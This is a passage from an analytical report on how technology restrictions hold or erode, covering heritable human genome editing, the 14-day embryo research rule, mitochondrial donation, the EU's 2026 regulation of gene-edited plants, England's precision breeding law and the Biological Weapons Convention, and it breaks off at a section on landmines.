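He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and injected them with CRISPR-Cas9 to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy of the gene and resist most strains of the virus. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third edited child was born in 2019.

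The experiment went badly even by its own standards. He Jiankui's data suggested that both copies of the gene had changed in one twin but only one copy in the other, which would give her little protection against HIV. Neither girl had the natural mutation that scientists had studied. The embryos also had no disease to correct, and washing the father's sperm already prevents him from passing HIV to the child.

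The journalist Antonio Regalado found He Jiankui's trial in a Chinese online registry and first reported it in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November 2018. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui had briefed in advance, reported the births within hours. Three days later, he defended his work at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had already known of his plans. Some had urged him to stop, but none had made the plans public. The professional norm was strong enough for colleagues to disapprove in private, but their disapproval did not stop him.

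China had only guidelines against what he did. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about 430,000 dollars. China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

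The norm came out stronger as a rule against doing this now. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes He Jiankui as still the only researcher known to have edited human embryos for implantation. Others could have done so in secret. The article reports that a girl died in a Shanghai trial of non-heritable gene editing in 2025. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment had caused her death, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public. If a prestigious hospital could keep that quiet, a private clinic might be able to hide an edited pregnancy.

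The view that nobody should ever edit heritable human genes had already weakened before He's announcement. In 2017, the US academies of science and medicine concluded that heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious diseases, according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's work but said in their closing statement that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Charpentier and other prominent scientists responded in *Nature* in March 2019 by calling for a global moratorium. The next major report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), by the National Academy of Medicine, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society, again described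 conditions for a first use, limited to serious single-gene diseases. Scientists at the 2023 summit in London called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

### Counting to fourteen

A bright line is a limit so simple that anyone can see whether somebody has crossed it. The best-known one in biology bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

An American ethics board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains the choice. At about 14 days a faint band called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins, so this is arguably when a definite individual begins. The embryo is also still far too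 simple to feel pain. Warnock's committee wanted to let some research proceed in a country that would never agree on what an embryo is, and it did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on the fifteenth day.

The 14-day limit on embryo research is easier to enforce than a principle would be, because an inspector needs only the date of fertilisation. Warnock said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)). Similarly, a ban on transferring any edited embryo to a womb is much easier to police than the proposed rule allowing heritable editing for serious diseases only. KEDT reports that the US academies themselves expected trouble separating treatment from enhancement, since an edit that prevents muscular dystrophy might also make a healthy person stronger.

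The 14-day rule did not hold back scientists' work for its first 26 years in British law, because in 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than five or six days. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for almost two weeks and stopped because of the limit. Only the years since then provide evidence of whether the rule can hold when scientists are tempted to break it.

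Pressure to change the 14-day rule built quickly. Within two years, Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) had raised the question in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* The Health Council of the Netherlands has since recommended 28 days, provided researchers show they have no alternative (BioNews, *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14 day limit*). Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same limit in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). France may revise its rules on embryo research when it next updates its bioethics law (Willows, 2026, *Embryo research and stem cells in France*).

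The choice of 28 days is practical. Scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions from about that age, but development between days 14 and 28 is largely unobserved. The heart and spinal cord begin to form in those two weeks, and studying them might help explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida. Sceptics reply that scientists have had only a decade to study the second week, and that an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in a womb.

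A 28-day limit would be as easy to check as a 14-day one. But if Parliament extended the limit soon after it began to stop scientists from doing work they wanted to do, people would have less reason to believe in the new one. Supporters of an extension can answer that Warnock's committee chose a compromise for its own time, and that a democracy ought to revise such a compromise through public debate and then a vote. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics consulted more than a hundred members of the public at a Citizens' Summit and planned to publish its review in autumn 2026. In early December, its *Public dialogue* page still treated the future of the rule as open, and the 14-day limit remained in force.

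### Mitochondrial donation

Britain has allowed one kind of heritable change. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In the method used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondria, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children.

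Members of Parliament approved the technique in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The government had argued that it was not genetic modification, because it left the nuclear DNA unaltered. That definition helped, as did the requirements that only licensed clinics offer the technique and that the regulator approve each patient. Some women with faulty mitochondria also have no other way to have a healthy child of their own, because all their eggs carry too much of the fault for embryo screening to work.

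The Newcastle team reported its first results in July 2025. It had treated 22 women, seven of whom had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. Compared with the mothers' own fertilised eggs, the amount of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95% lower in six of the babies and 77–88% lower in the other two. None had signs of mitochondrial disease. These are good results, but the children were all very young, and some had a small amount of their mother's faulty DNA, which might increase with age.

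Britain still bans heritable editing more than a decade after making the exception. Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, but in the United States the budget clause blocks it. Clinics there needed the FDA's permission for such work even before Congress passed the clause. In 2015 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used a related technique without that permission to create an embryo in New York, then transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. A boy was born in April 2016. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

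### New companies and new laws

In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat patients with non-heritable gene therapy, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. Like Chemours with its newer refrigerants, they have a business reason to support the restriction. A moratorium would add little in countries that already have bans without an end date, but it would matter more in the United States, where the restriction has to be renewed every year.

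Investors have begun to fund research on editing human embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about a hundred people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some hoped to use embryo editing to make children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in New York.

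Origin Genomics tests its gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos and has no permission to start a pregnancy. Tie hopes the company's data will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). She was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no role in the company. Origin also plans to offer mitochondrial donation if American law changes. That might give it a legal product long before editing does.

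The science has also improved. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has sometimes caused the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter without cutting both strands. In the summer of 2026, Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli's at Columbia University reported that base editing reduced chromosome damage in human embryos. Hunt quotes Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a "non-starter" but now thinks it could become possible. Both teams still found unintended edits elsewhere in the genome, and embryos in which only some cells had the intended change.

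Japan's lawmakers, by contrast, have tightened restrictions. The country's guidelines already forbade the transfer of edited embryos but carried no penalties, according to the government's science agency, JST (2025). In July 2026 parliament passed a law with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen (roughly 65,000 dollars), or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”* (2026). The penalties begin in July 2027 and laboratory research remains legal, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*.

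Human cloning is unexpectedly under discussion again now that scientists can grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. In Harvard Gazette's *You’re getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026), Regalado says some very rich people who want to live for ever are interested in having clones of themselves. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun adds that none of the embryo-like structures can yet develop into a human being.

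### Four explanations

**Moral conviction** explains why the bans are so old and broad. Governments passed many of them before there was any technology to assess, and the wording of Article 13 does not concern safety. In Gallup's polls since 2001, more than four in five Americans have called human cloning morally wrong. Opinion on gene editing is more divided. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, 72% thought it appropriate for treating a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% for raising intelligence. Yet 65% said it would take the technology too far if its development required tests on human embryos, which it would. The British vote on mitochondria shows that legislators who oppose heritable changes in general may accept one for a group of patients they can picture.

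**Poor safety** is the reason scientists give most often for these limits. Ian Wilmut's team started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb, Dolly. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two surviving infants. Nobody could responsibly try that with women and children. But a restriction that rests on safety weakens as the technology improves. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that countries will stop agreeing about heritable editing once somebody shows that it is safe and effective. The new startups fit that prediction, but so far Japan's law does not.

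Proving safety is also difficult. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt that there is no way to test a pregnancy without "an actual pregnancy and a child". Animal studies can reduce the uncertainty, but some child would still have to be the first born this way, and harm to later generations could take decades to appear.

Low demand probably explains more than either. A couple at risk of passing on a disease can already make several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer a healthy one. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant mutation, which causes disease even when inherited from only one parent, each embryo has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The chance that all five of five embryos inherit it is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, the chance that all five embryos inherit the disease is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. Only a few couples, such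 as two people who both have cystic fibrosis, would need editing to have a healthy child who is genetically their own. Most people with inherited diseases who want healthy children could use screening, so the hundreds of millions of patients Tie speaks of are a poor measure of what editing would add.

The arithmetic somewhat overstates how well screening works, because many embryos die or fail to implant. If a couple has only two usable embryos, the chance that both carry a dominant mutation is 25%. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who want to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave them one healthy embryo, and Nicole miscarried. The Ezras have since invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to it.

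Screening is a much weaker substitute for editing when the goal is enhancement. Parents can choose only among the embryos they make, whereas editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. For now, enhancement through editing is mostly hypothetical, because traits such as height and intelligence are influenced by thousands of variants, each with a slight effect, and scientists don't know which ones they could change safely. But companies already sell embryo screening for both traits, so some parents evidently want to select for them.

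**Few practitioners** is the weakest of the four. Heritable editing requires an embryologist, a fertility clinic and human eggs, and most people with access to these depend on a licence they could lose, so the rules are easier to enforce than a rule against launching balloons. But there are thousands of fertility clinics, CRISPR is cheap, and He Jiankui was a little-known scientist with a small team. Doctors can also avoid a national rule by going abroad, as Zhang did when he went to Mexico. The lawyer R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the US academies' 2017 committee, now worries about "genome-editing tourism".

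Mitochondrial donation comes closest to testing these explanations against one another. Its effects are heritable, its long-term safety was uncertain when Parliament voted, and few clinics could do it. It differed from editing most clearly in that it could help a group of patients whom screening could not, and Parliament made an exception for them. One case can't settle the matter, and leaving nuclear genes alone surely made the vote easier. Still, the exception suggests that the ban on editing depends a good deal on embryo screening, and would face more pressure if editing offered something many parents want and can't get otherwise.

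### Whether to lift the limits

The best argument for lifting the ban on heritable editing is that it could help the few couples for whom screening doesn't work. An edit that reliably removed a fatal mutation would spare the child and its descendants. It could also save affected embryos that clinics now discard, which matters to people who think embryos have moral status. Tie argues that if editing can be proved safe, it is unethical not to pursue it. A licensed system might keep desperate parents away from clinics in countries with looser rules.

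Opponents answer that people who never agreed to the risk would inherit any mistake, and that for most families screening achieves the same result with far less danger. They also doubt that editing would stop at disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies. Zoloth fears a society where the rich buy genetic advantages for their children. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who thinks editing may eventually help some patients, worries that a company in a hurry will make a mistake and set back the field.

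Laboratory experiments still produce unintended edits, so the case against starting a pregnancy now is much stronger than the case for it. The American budget clause is harder to defend, because it stops the FDA from examining evidence as well as from approving anything. Without it, the agency could read an application from a company such as Origin, publish what it would need to know about safety, and still refuse. Supporters of the clause might reply that a regulator allowed to decide on applications could be lobbied into approving them, and that a ban on even reviewing them is the clearest limit available.

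## How new definitions and exceptions narrow a restriction

Britain made an exception for mitochondrial donation and kept its ban on heritable editing. In June 2026 the EU made a much bigger exception to its restriction on GM crops. From July 2028 it will treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones, even in countries that have banned GM crops for decades. The laws on GM crops stay in force, and they apply to a plant with a gene from a bacterium just as strictly as before. Supporters of gene editing got most of what they wanted by changing which plants those laws cover.

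### A definition based on the breeder's method

A process-based definition classifies a thing by how it was made, and a product-based definition classifies it by its traits. Directive 2001/18 is process-based, defining a GM organism as one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that doesn't happen naturally through mating or recombination. Two identical plants can therefore have different legal status if their breeders used different methods.

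The directive always exempted mutagenesis. Since the 1950s breeders have used this method to create new varieties, exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and then searching the resulting plants for useful mutations. The exemption was awkward because mutagenesis alters genes in a way that mating doesn't, but farmers had grown these varieties for decades when legislators exempted the method. The distinction was easy to apply because the main alternative was to insert genes from another species, and a laboratory could usually find those genes in a harvested crop.

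With gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, a breeder can change one chosen letter of a plant's DNA, and the result may be identical to a plant that mutated by chance. European GM testing laboratories concluded in 2023 that no analytical method can tell two such plants apart. An inspector who suspects that a shipment contains these edited plants can check the paperwork but can't confirm the suspicion by testing them.

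### The ruling of July 2018

Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged a French law that exempted all mutagenesis from the GM rules. They were worried mainly about new herbicide-resistant varieties. A French court asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the EU's GM directive, and the EU court ruled on 25 July 2018 in case C-528/16.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) says that all mutagenesis produces GM organisms and that the directive exempts only methods with a long safety record. Newer methods can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and can produce new varieties much faster, so the court reasoned that their risks might be similar. Exempting them would go against the precautionary principle, on which the directive is based.

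The biotech industry had argued that gene editing differs little from what nature or radiation does, according to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018). The court's adviser, the Advocate-General, had also recommended a different ruling. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing an edited cabbage at the time, asked whether he now had to remove it. "It's still the same plant," he told *Nature*, as EU Law Analysis (2018) reports.

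The court was interpreting a law from 2001 and did not need to decide whether edited plants are dangerous. Its point about speed is reasonable, since breeders can edit a plant far faster than they can find a useful mutation by chance. The comparison with foreign genes fits small edits less well, because the directive exempts radiation breeding, which can produce the same mutations.

### Eight years to a new law

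The ruling left edited plants under rules that officials could hardly enforce, and in November 2019 the member states asked the Commission for a study. The study found in 2021 that the GM laws were not fit for regulating these plants. In July 2023 the Commission proposed to split the plants into two categories and exempt one from the GM rules. Parliament adopted its position in April 2024, but the member states took another year to agree on theirs. Negotiators reached a deal on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*.

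The deal narrowly passed the Council on 21 April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. The eighteen governments in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs*, just above the 65% required. The margin was about seven million people, so losing one supporter the size of Portugal or Sweden would have stopped the law. Unlike deadlock over a single GM crop, deadlock over a new law leaves the old one in force.

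The second-reading rules in Parliament favoured the new law, because the Council's text passes unless a majority of all members, about 360, votes to amend or reject it. On 17 June 2026, members adopted the text by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions.

### The two categories

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders have edited at chosen points or given DNA from plants they could cross with. No DNA from any other source may remain, including tools the breeder inserted temporarily. Such a plant belongs to category 1 if it meets these conditions:

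- An edit at a chosen point may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such edits.
- DNA from a plant that could be crossed with this one must be a continuous sequence. Breeders may also flip or move a sequence the plant already has. None of these changes may interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among plants it could cross with.
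- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the genome. An ordinary potato has four copies, which allows 80 changes, and bread wheat has six, which allows 120.
- The changes must not be meant to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

Any other plant under the regulation belongs to category 2. The table compares the main rules.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
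|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Officials check the criteria; no GM risk assessment | Risk assessment and authorisation under GM law |
| Seed label | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GM |
| Food label | None | GM |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited, but unavoidable traces don't break the rules | Prohibited |
| Patents | Allowed; applicants must disclose those they know of | Allowed |

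The rules for category 2 are also somewhat looser than those for other GM crops. Officials can waive environmental monitoring if the company shows it is unnecessary, and an authorisation normally has no time limit after its first renewal.

The regulation applies from 17 July 2028. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the adoption of detailed evidence rules for early 2028, so breeders may have only a few months' notice of exactly what they must prove.

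### An apple and an oilseed rape

Suppose a company adds a gene for disease resistance from a wild crab apple to a popular eating apple, without interrupting any of the apple's own genes. Most Europeans with an opinion supported such an apple in the 2010 survey. Before a field trial, the company sends the DNA data to the authority in the country where it wants to plant. The authority has 30 working days to write a report. The Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object, and if nobody does, the authority decides within 10 working days.

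The procedure takes about eleven weeks, and the decision also covers sale. If somebody objects, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA. National officials give an opinion on the Commission's draft but can't block it, so the kind of deadlock that held up maize 1507 for more than a decade can't happen. Nurseries must label the trees, but shops don't have to label the apples. Austria can't stop its farmers from planting the trees.

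Suppose another company changes one DNA letter in oilseed rape so that it survives a weedkiller. This change is much smaller than the apple's, which added thousands of letters, but the rape goes into category 2 because it is meant to tolerate weedkiller. EFSA assesses it, and a request for more data can normally add at most six months. Governments then vote under the old rules. If the Commission authorises the crop, its products carry a GM label and any EU country can ban its cultivation.

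A breeder who found the same mutation after treating seeds with chemicals would face none of this, and European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by such methods. The European Parliament and Council justify the exclusion on the grounds that these crops can encourage resistant weeds or heavier spraying, but concede that this is true whatever the breeding technique. The exclusion may be good pesticide policy, but it does not depend on whether the plant could have arisen naturally.

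The label "product-based" in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) is only partly right, because the breeder's method still determines whether the regulation applies. Canada's system is closer to purely product-based, because its regulators ask whether a plant has a new trait, however the breeder produced it.

### Who changed sides

France, Italy and Poland voted in 2014 against growing maize 1507 but supported the new law in 2026. The French government had even welcomed the court's ruling, according to Agence Europe's *French government welcomes European Court of Justice's clarification*. Austria and Hungary opposed both the maize and the law.

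Farm organisations were divided. Coldiretti, Italy's largest, spent years campaigning against GM crops but supports gene editing, which Italian politicians call "assisted evolution techniques". Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, welcomed the vote as a "landmark decision". Via Campesina, a movement of small farmers, had called the 2018 ruling a historic victory.

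This report has no party breakdown of the final vote, but HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* gives one for an amendment that failed 269 to 357. About 85% of the centre-right and liberal members who voted opposed it, as did roughly three quarters of two groups further right. Most Socialists, Greens and Left members supported it. At least 68 of the amendment's supporters did not vote against the law itself, so some members evidently wanted changes but preferred the law as it stood to no law.

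Supporters cited climate, competitiveness and food security. The Council wanted to reduce dependence on imports and let European producers compete on equal terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). The Brussels Times lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize as products already available or well advanced outside the EU. Some of these, unlike the first GM crops, might appeal to shoppers.

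Several concessions made the law easier to support. The Commission's proposal would have let herbicide-tolerant plants into category 1 and ended national bans on growing category 2 plants. Parliament insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants from category 1, and the final text keeps the national bans. Poland objected to patents, then drafted a compromise on them while it chaired the Council in 2025. Breeders gained too, because the limit of 20 changes, which the Commission had proposed per plant, became a limit per genome copy. It is unclear which concession won which vote, but the Council margin was only 1.6 percentage points, so any of them could have been decisive.

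### Objections to the new category

Five governments explain their opposition in statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026). Austria argues that exempting category 1 plants from risk assessment breaches the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on GM organisms. Hungary says the categories depend on the type and number of genetic changes and ignore the new properties those changes give the plant.

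Supporters reply that plants which could have arisen by conventional breeding carry risks comparable to those of conventionally bred plants, for which nobody demands a GM risk assessment. General food-safety law still applies, including emergency powers to withdraw a product. This is a good answer for a plant with one or two small edits, but a weaker one for a wheat with 120 changes, because a breeder can choose changes that work together, and chance is very unlikely to produce that combination.

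Austria also says that nobody has given a scientific reason for the exact limits. The French food-safety agency had criticised the limits in the 2023 proposal, and EFSA answered in 2024 that the scientific literature supported them. The final limits differ from the proposed ones, and Austria complains that edits outside protein-coding DNA no longer count towards the limit of three. Any exact number is partly arbitrary, as the 14-day limit on embryo research is, but an applicant and an official can both check whether a count exceeds 20.

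The lack of labels on food drew the broadest opposition, and Slovakia gave it as its main reason for voting No. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a consumer group, told AgNavigator that the law creates a category of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Supporters answer that seed labels and a public database let farmers and food companies avoid these plants, and that inspectors couldn't test for them in food anyway. Inspectors can't reliably test whether a carrot is organic either, but organic labels work because farms and traders keep records. Austria asks how organic farmers can keep edited plants out of their animal feed without such records, and the law does little for them beyond tolerating unavoidable traces.

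Organic groups worry most about patents. Arche Noah, an Austrian seed-saving association, counts roughly 2,000 patent applications worldwide on plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*, and fears that small breeders will lose access to breeding material. Parliament asked in 2024 for a ban on patents and for labels on food, but got neither. Its members later voted down last-minute amendments on patents (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

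Companies must disclose the patents they know of and say whether they will license their own on fair terms. Officials won't verify these declarations. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct and, a year after the first products reach the market, assess the effects of patents. It can propose binding rules if small breeders are suffering, but by then large companies will have an established business to defend.

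A Japanese company has sold a gene-edited tomato since 2021, so Jan Plagge, president of the organic federation IFOAM Organics Europe, goes too far in calling the promised benefits "pure speculation". But few edited crops are on sale anywhere, and drought tolerance is much harder to achieve than resistance to one disease because it usually depends on many genes.

### England's simpler exemption

England departed from the EU's rules with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, passed in March 2023. The Act exempts a "precision bred" plant from GM law if its genetic changes could have resulted from traditional breeding or natural processes. The system for plants opened in November 2025. A breeder notifies the environment ministry, whose scientific advisers check whether the plant qualifies, and the Food Standards Agency must authorise any food or feed made from it.

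The English law has no numerical limits, so the advisers judge each plant. This approach is more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. The law also doesn't exclude herbicide tolerance or require a label on the food. England is stricter in one respect, because its food agency can demand a safety assessment, while the EU will only check whether a plant meets the criteria. The Act also covers farm animals, though ministers brought in the rules for plants first. Scotland and Wales have kept the older rules on growing such crops.

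The British government had a majority in the House of Commons and did not need votes from Austria or the Greens. This is probably why it could pass a law without trait exclusions, while the Commission had to accept them. England's law took ten months from proposal to adoption, compared with three years for the EU's, but a new British government could undo the English law more easily.

### The end of the restriction, or a smaller one that lasts

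Opponents fear that category 1 will grow until little remains of the restriction. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were narrowed this way, as officials exempted one group of experiments after another. The EU regulation makes some growth easy because the Commission can revise the numerical criteria itself when science shows that nature or conventional breeding produces larger changes. A revision takes effect unless Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the Council, by a qualified majority, objects within two months. The nine governments that withheld their support in April 2026 came close to stopping the law, but they would be too few to block a revision.

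The Commission can't use this power to admit herbicide-tolerant or insecticidal plants, or plants with genes from species they couldn't cross with. Admitting any of these would need a new law, which a blocking minority could prevent. Most GM crops that farmers grow elsewhere belong to one of these groups, so the largest part of the old restriction is still hard to repeal.

Parliament shows no sign of wanting to repeal the restriction on GM crops. After passing the new law freeing edited plants, members voted by 460 to 189, with 14 abstentions, to object to the renewed authorisation of a GM maize for import, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*. Parliament has about 720 seats, so at least 170 members must have supported both the law and the objection. Such objections don't bind the Commission, so they are an easy way to please voters, but they suggest that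 voters still dislike GM crops.

The exception may reduce the temptation to grow the crops that remain restricted. Suppose a potato with a foreign gene for disease resistance would save a farmer 300 euros a hectare, and a gene-edited potato would save 250. Once the edited potato is legal, growing the restricted one would save the farmer only 50 euros more per hectare. Seed companies can also earn money from category 1 crops, which gives them less reason to spend it fighting the restrictions on the rest. Italy's government is seeking a similar exception by arguing that the old votes don't cover new reactor types, but that exception would cover almost every reactor anyone wants to build.

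The evidence so far suggests that the carve-out protects the restriction on plants with foreign genes. It exempted the plants that were hardest to police, which Europeans minded less than the ones still restricted. The numerical limits for category 1 are more likely to be loosened, because loosening them requires no new majority. Both judgements could prove wrong if the lack of food labels causes a scandal. Unlabelled imports helped turn shoppers against GM food in 1996, and from 2028 shoppers won't be able to tell which apples are gene-edited.

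## Restrictions between rival states

The value of not building a weapon depends on what a rival does. A government may sincerely want a weapon to disappear and still build it, because it fears being the only one without it. GM crops are different, because a country that bans them doesn't become less safe when its neighbour grows them.

### A two-state example

Suppose two rival states have each promised not to use a weapon. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation. The numbers are invented.

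| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its promise | 3 | 0 |
| State breaks its promise | 2 | 1 |

If a state keeps its promise, it gets 3 when its rival does the same and 0 when the rival doesn't. If it breaks its promise, it gets 2 when the rival keeps its own and 1 when the rival doesn't. When the probability that the rival keeps its promise is p, keeping the promise is worth 3p on average and breaking it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping it is therefore worth at least as much as breaking it when p is at least 50%. If p is 70%, keeping the promise is worth 2.1 and breaking it 1.7. If p is 30%, keeping it is worth 0.9 and breaking it 1.3, so a state would break the promise even if it would like everybody to keep it.

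Now suppose that cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the weapon could win a war. The expected value of cheating is then 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than that of restraint. Even a state that is certain of its rival's honesty would gain by cheating, so trust is no longer enough. The expected penalty for cheating (the chance of detection times the size of the penalty) must reach 1. That requires a penalty of 2 if inspectors would catch half of all cheats, or 20 if they would catch only 5%.

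Game theorists call the first version an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used both to explain why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, helps in both versions. It gives honest states a reason to trust each other and makes cheaters more likely to be caught.

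The rival often imposes the penalty by starting to use the weapon too, which leaves both states with 1 a year instead of 3. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is caught and then loses 2 a year, so a state caught after one year soon loses more than it gained, while one that stays hidden for twenty years gains throughout.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Members promised not to develop, make or stockpile germs as weapons, but they didn't have to let anyone check. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation.

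The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Germs take days to make soldiers ill and can blow back on the army that releases them, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried that their research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

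Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme. Around 1973 they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a maker of medicines. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus at dozens of sites. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme.

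The Soviet leaders may have been playing the first version of the example with very little trust, rather than the second, with a large gain from cheating and almost no chance of detection. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. If their superiors thought the same, they would have cheated even if they preferred a world without these weapons. Inspections of American laboratories might have changed their minds. However, Biopreparat was very large for a precaution, so some of its sponsors presumably thought the weapons were useful.

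From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The Bush administration then rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The objection was partly self-interested, but the point about cheats is hard to answer, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist can destroy a culture within hours and regrow it from a vial. Inspections would have raised the chance of detection, though perhaps not by much.

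The treaty still seems to have had some effect. It has 189 members, and no government now admits to having biological weapons, whereas the United States openly had a programme before 1969. States that cheat must also hide their work, which makes it harder. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Soviet secrecy slowed scientists down by keeping them from learning from one another. Verfassungsblog also describes several bioweapons programmes as having achieved less than their sponsors wanted. It is harder to say how many states would have built such weapons without the treaty, since most had little use for them.

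### Landmines: a rival that never promised

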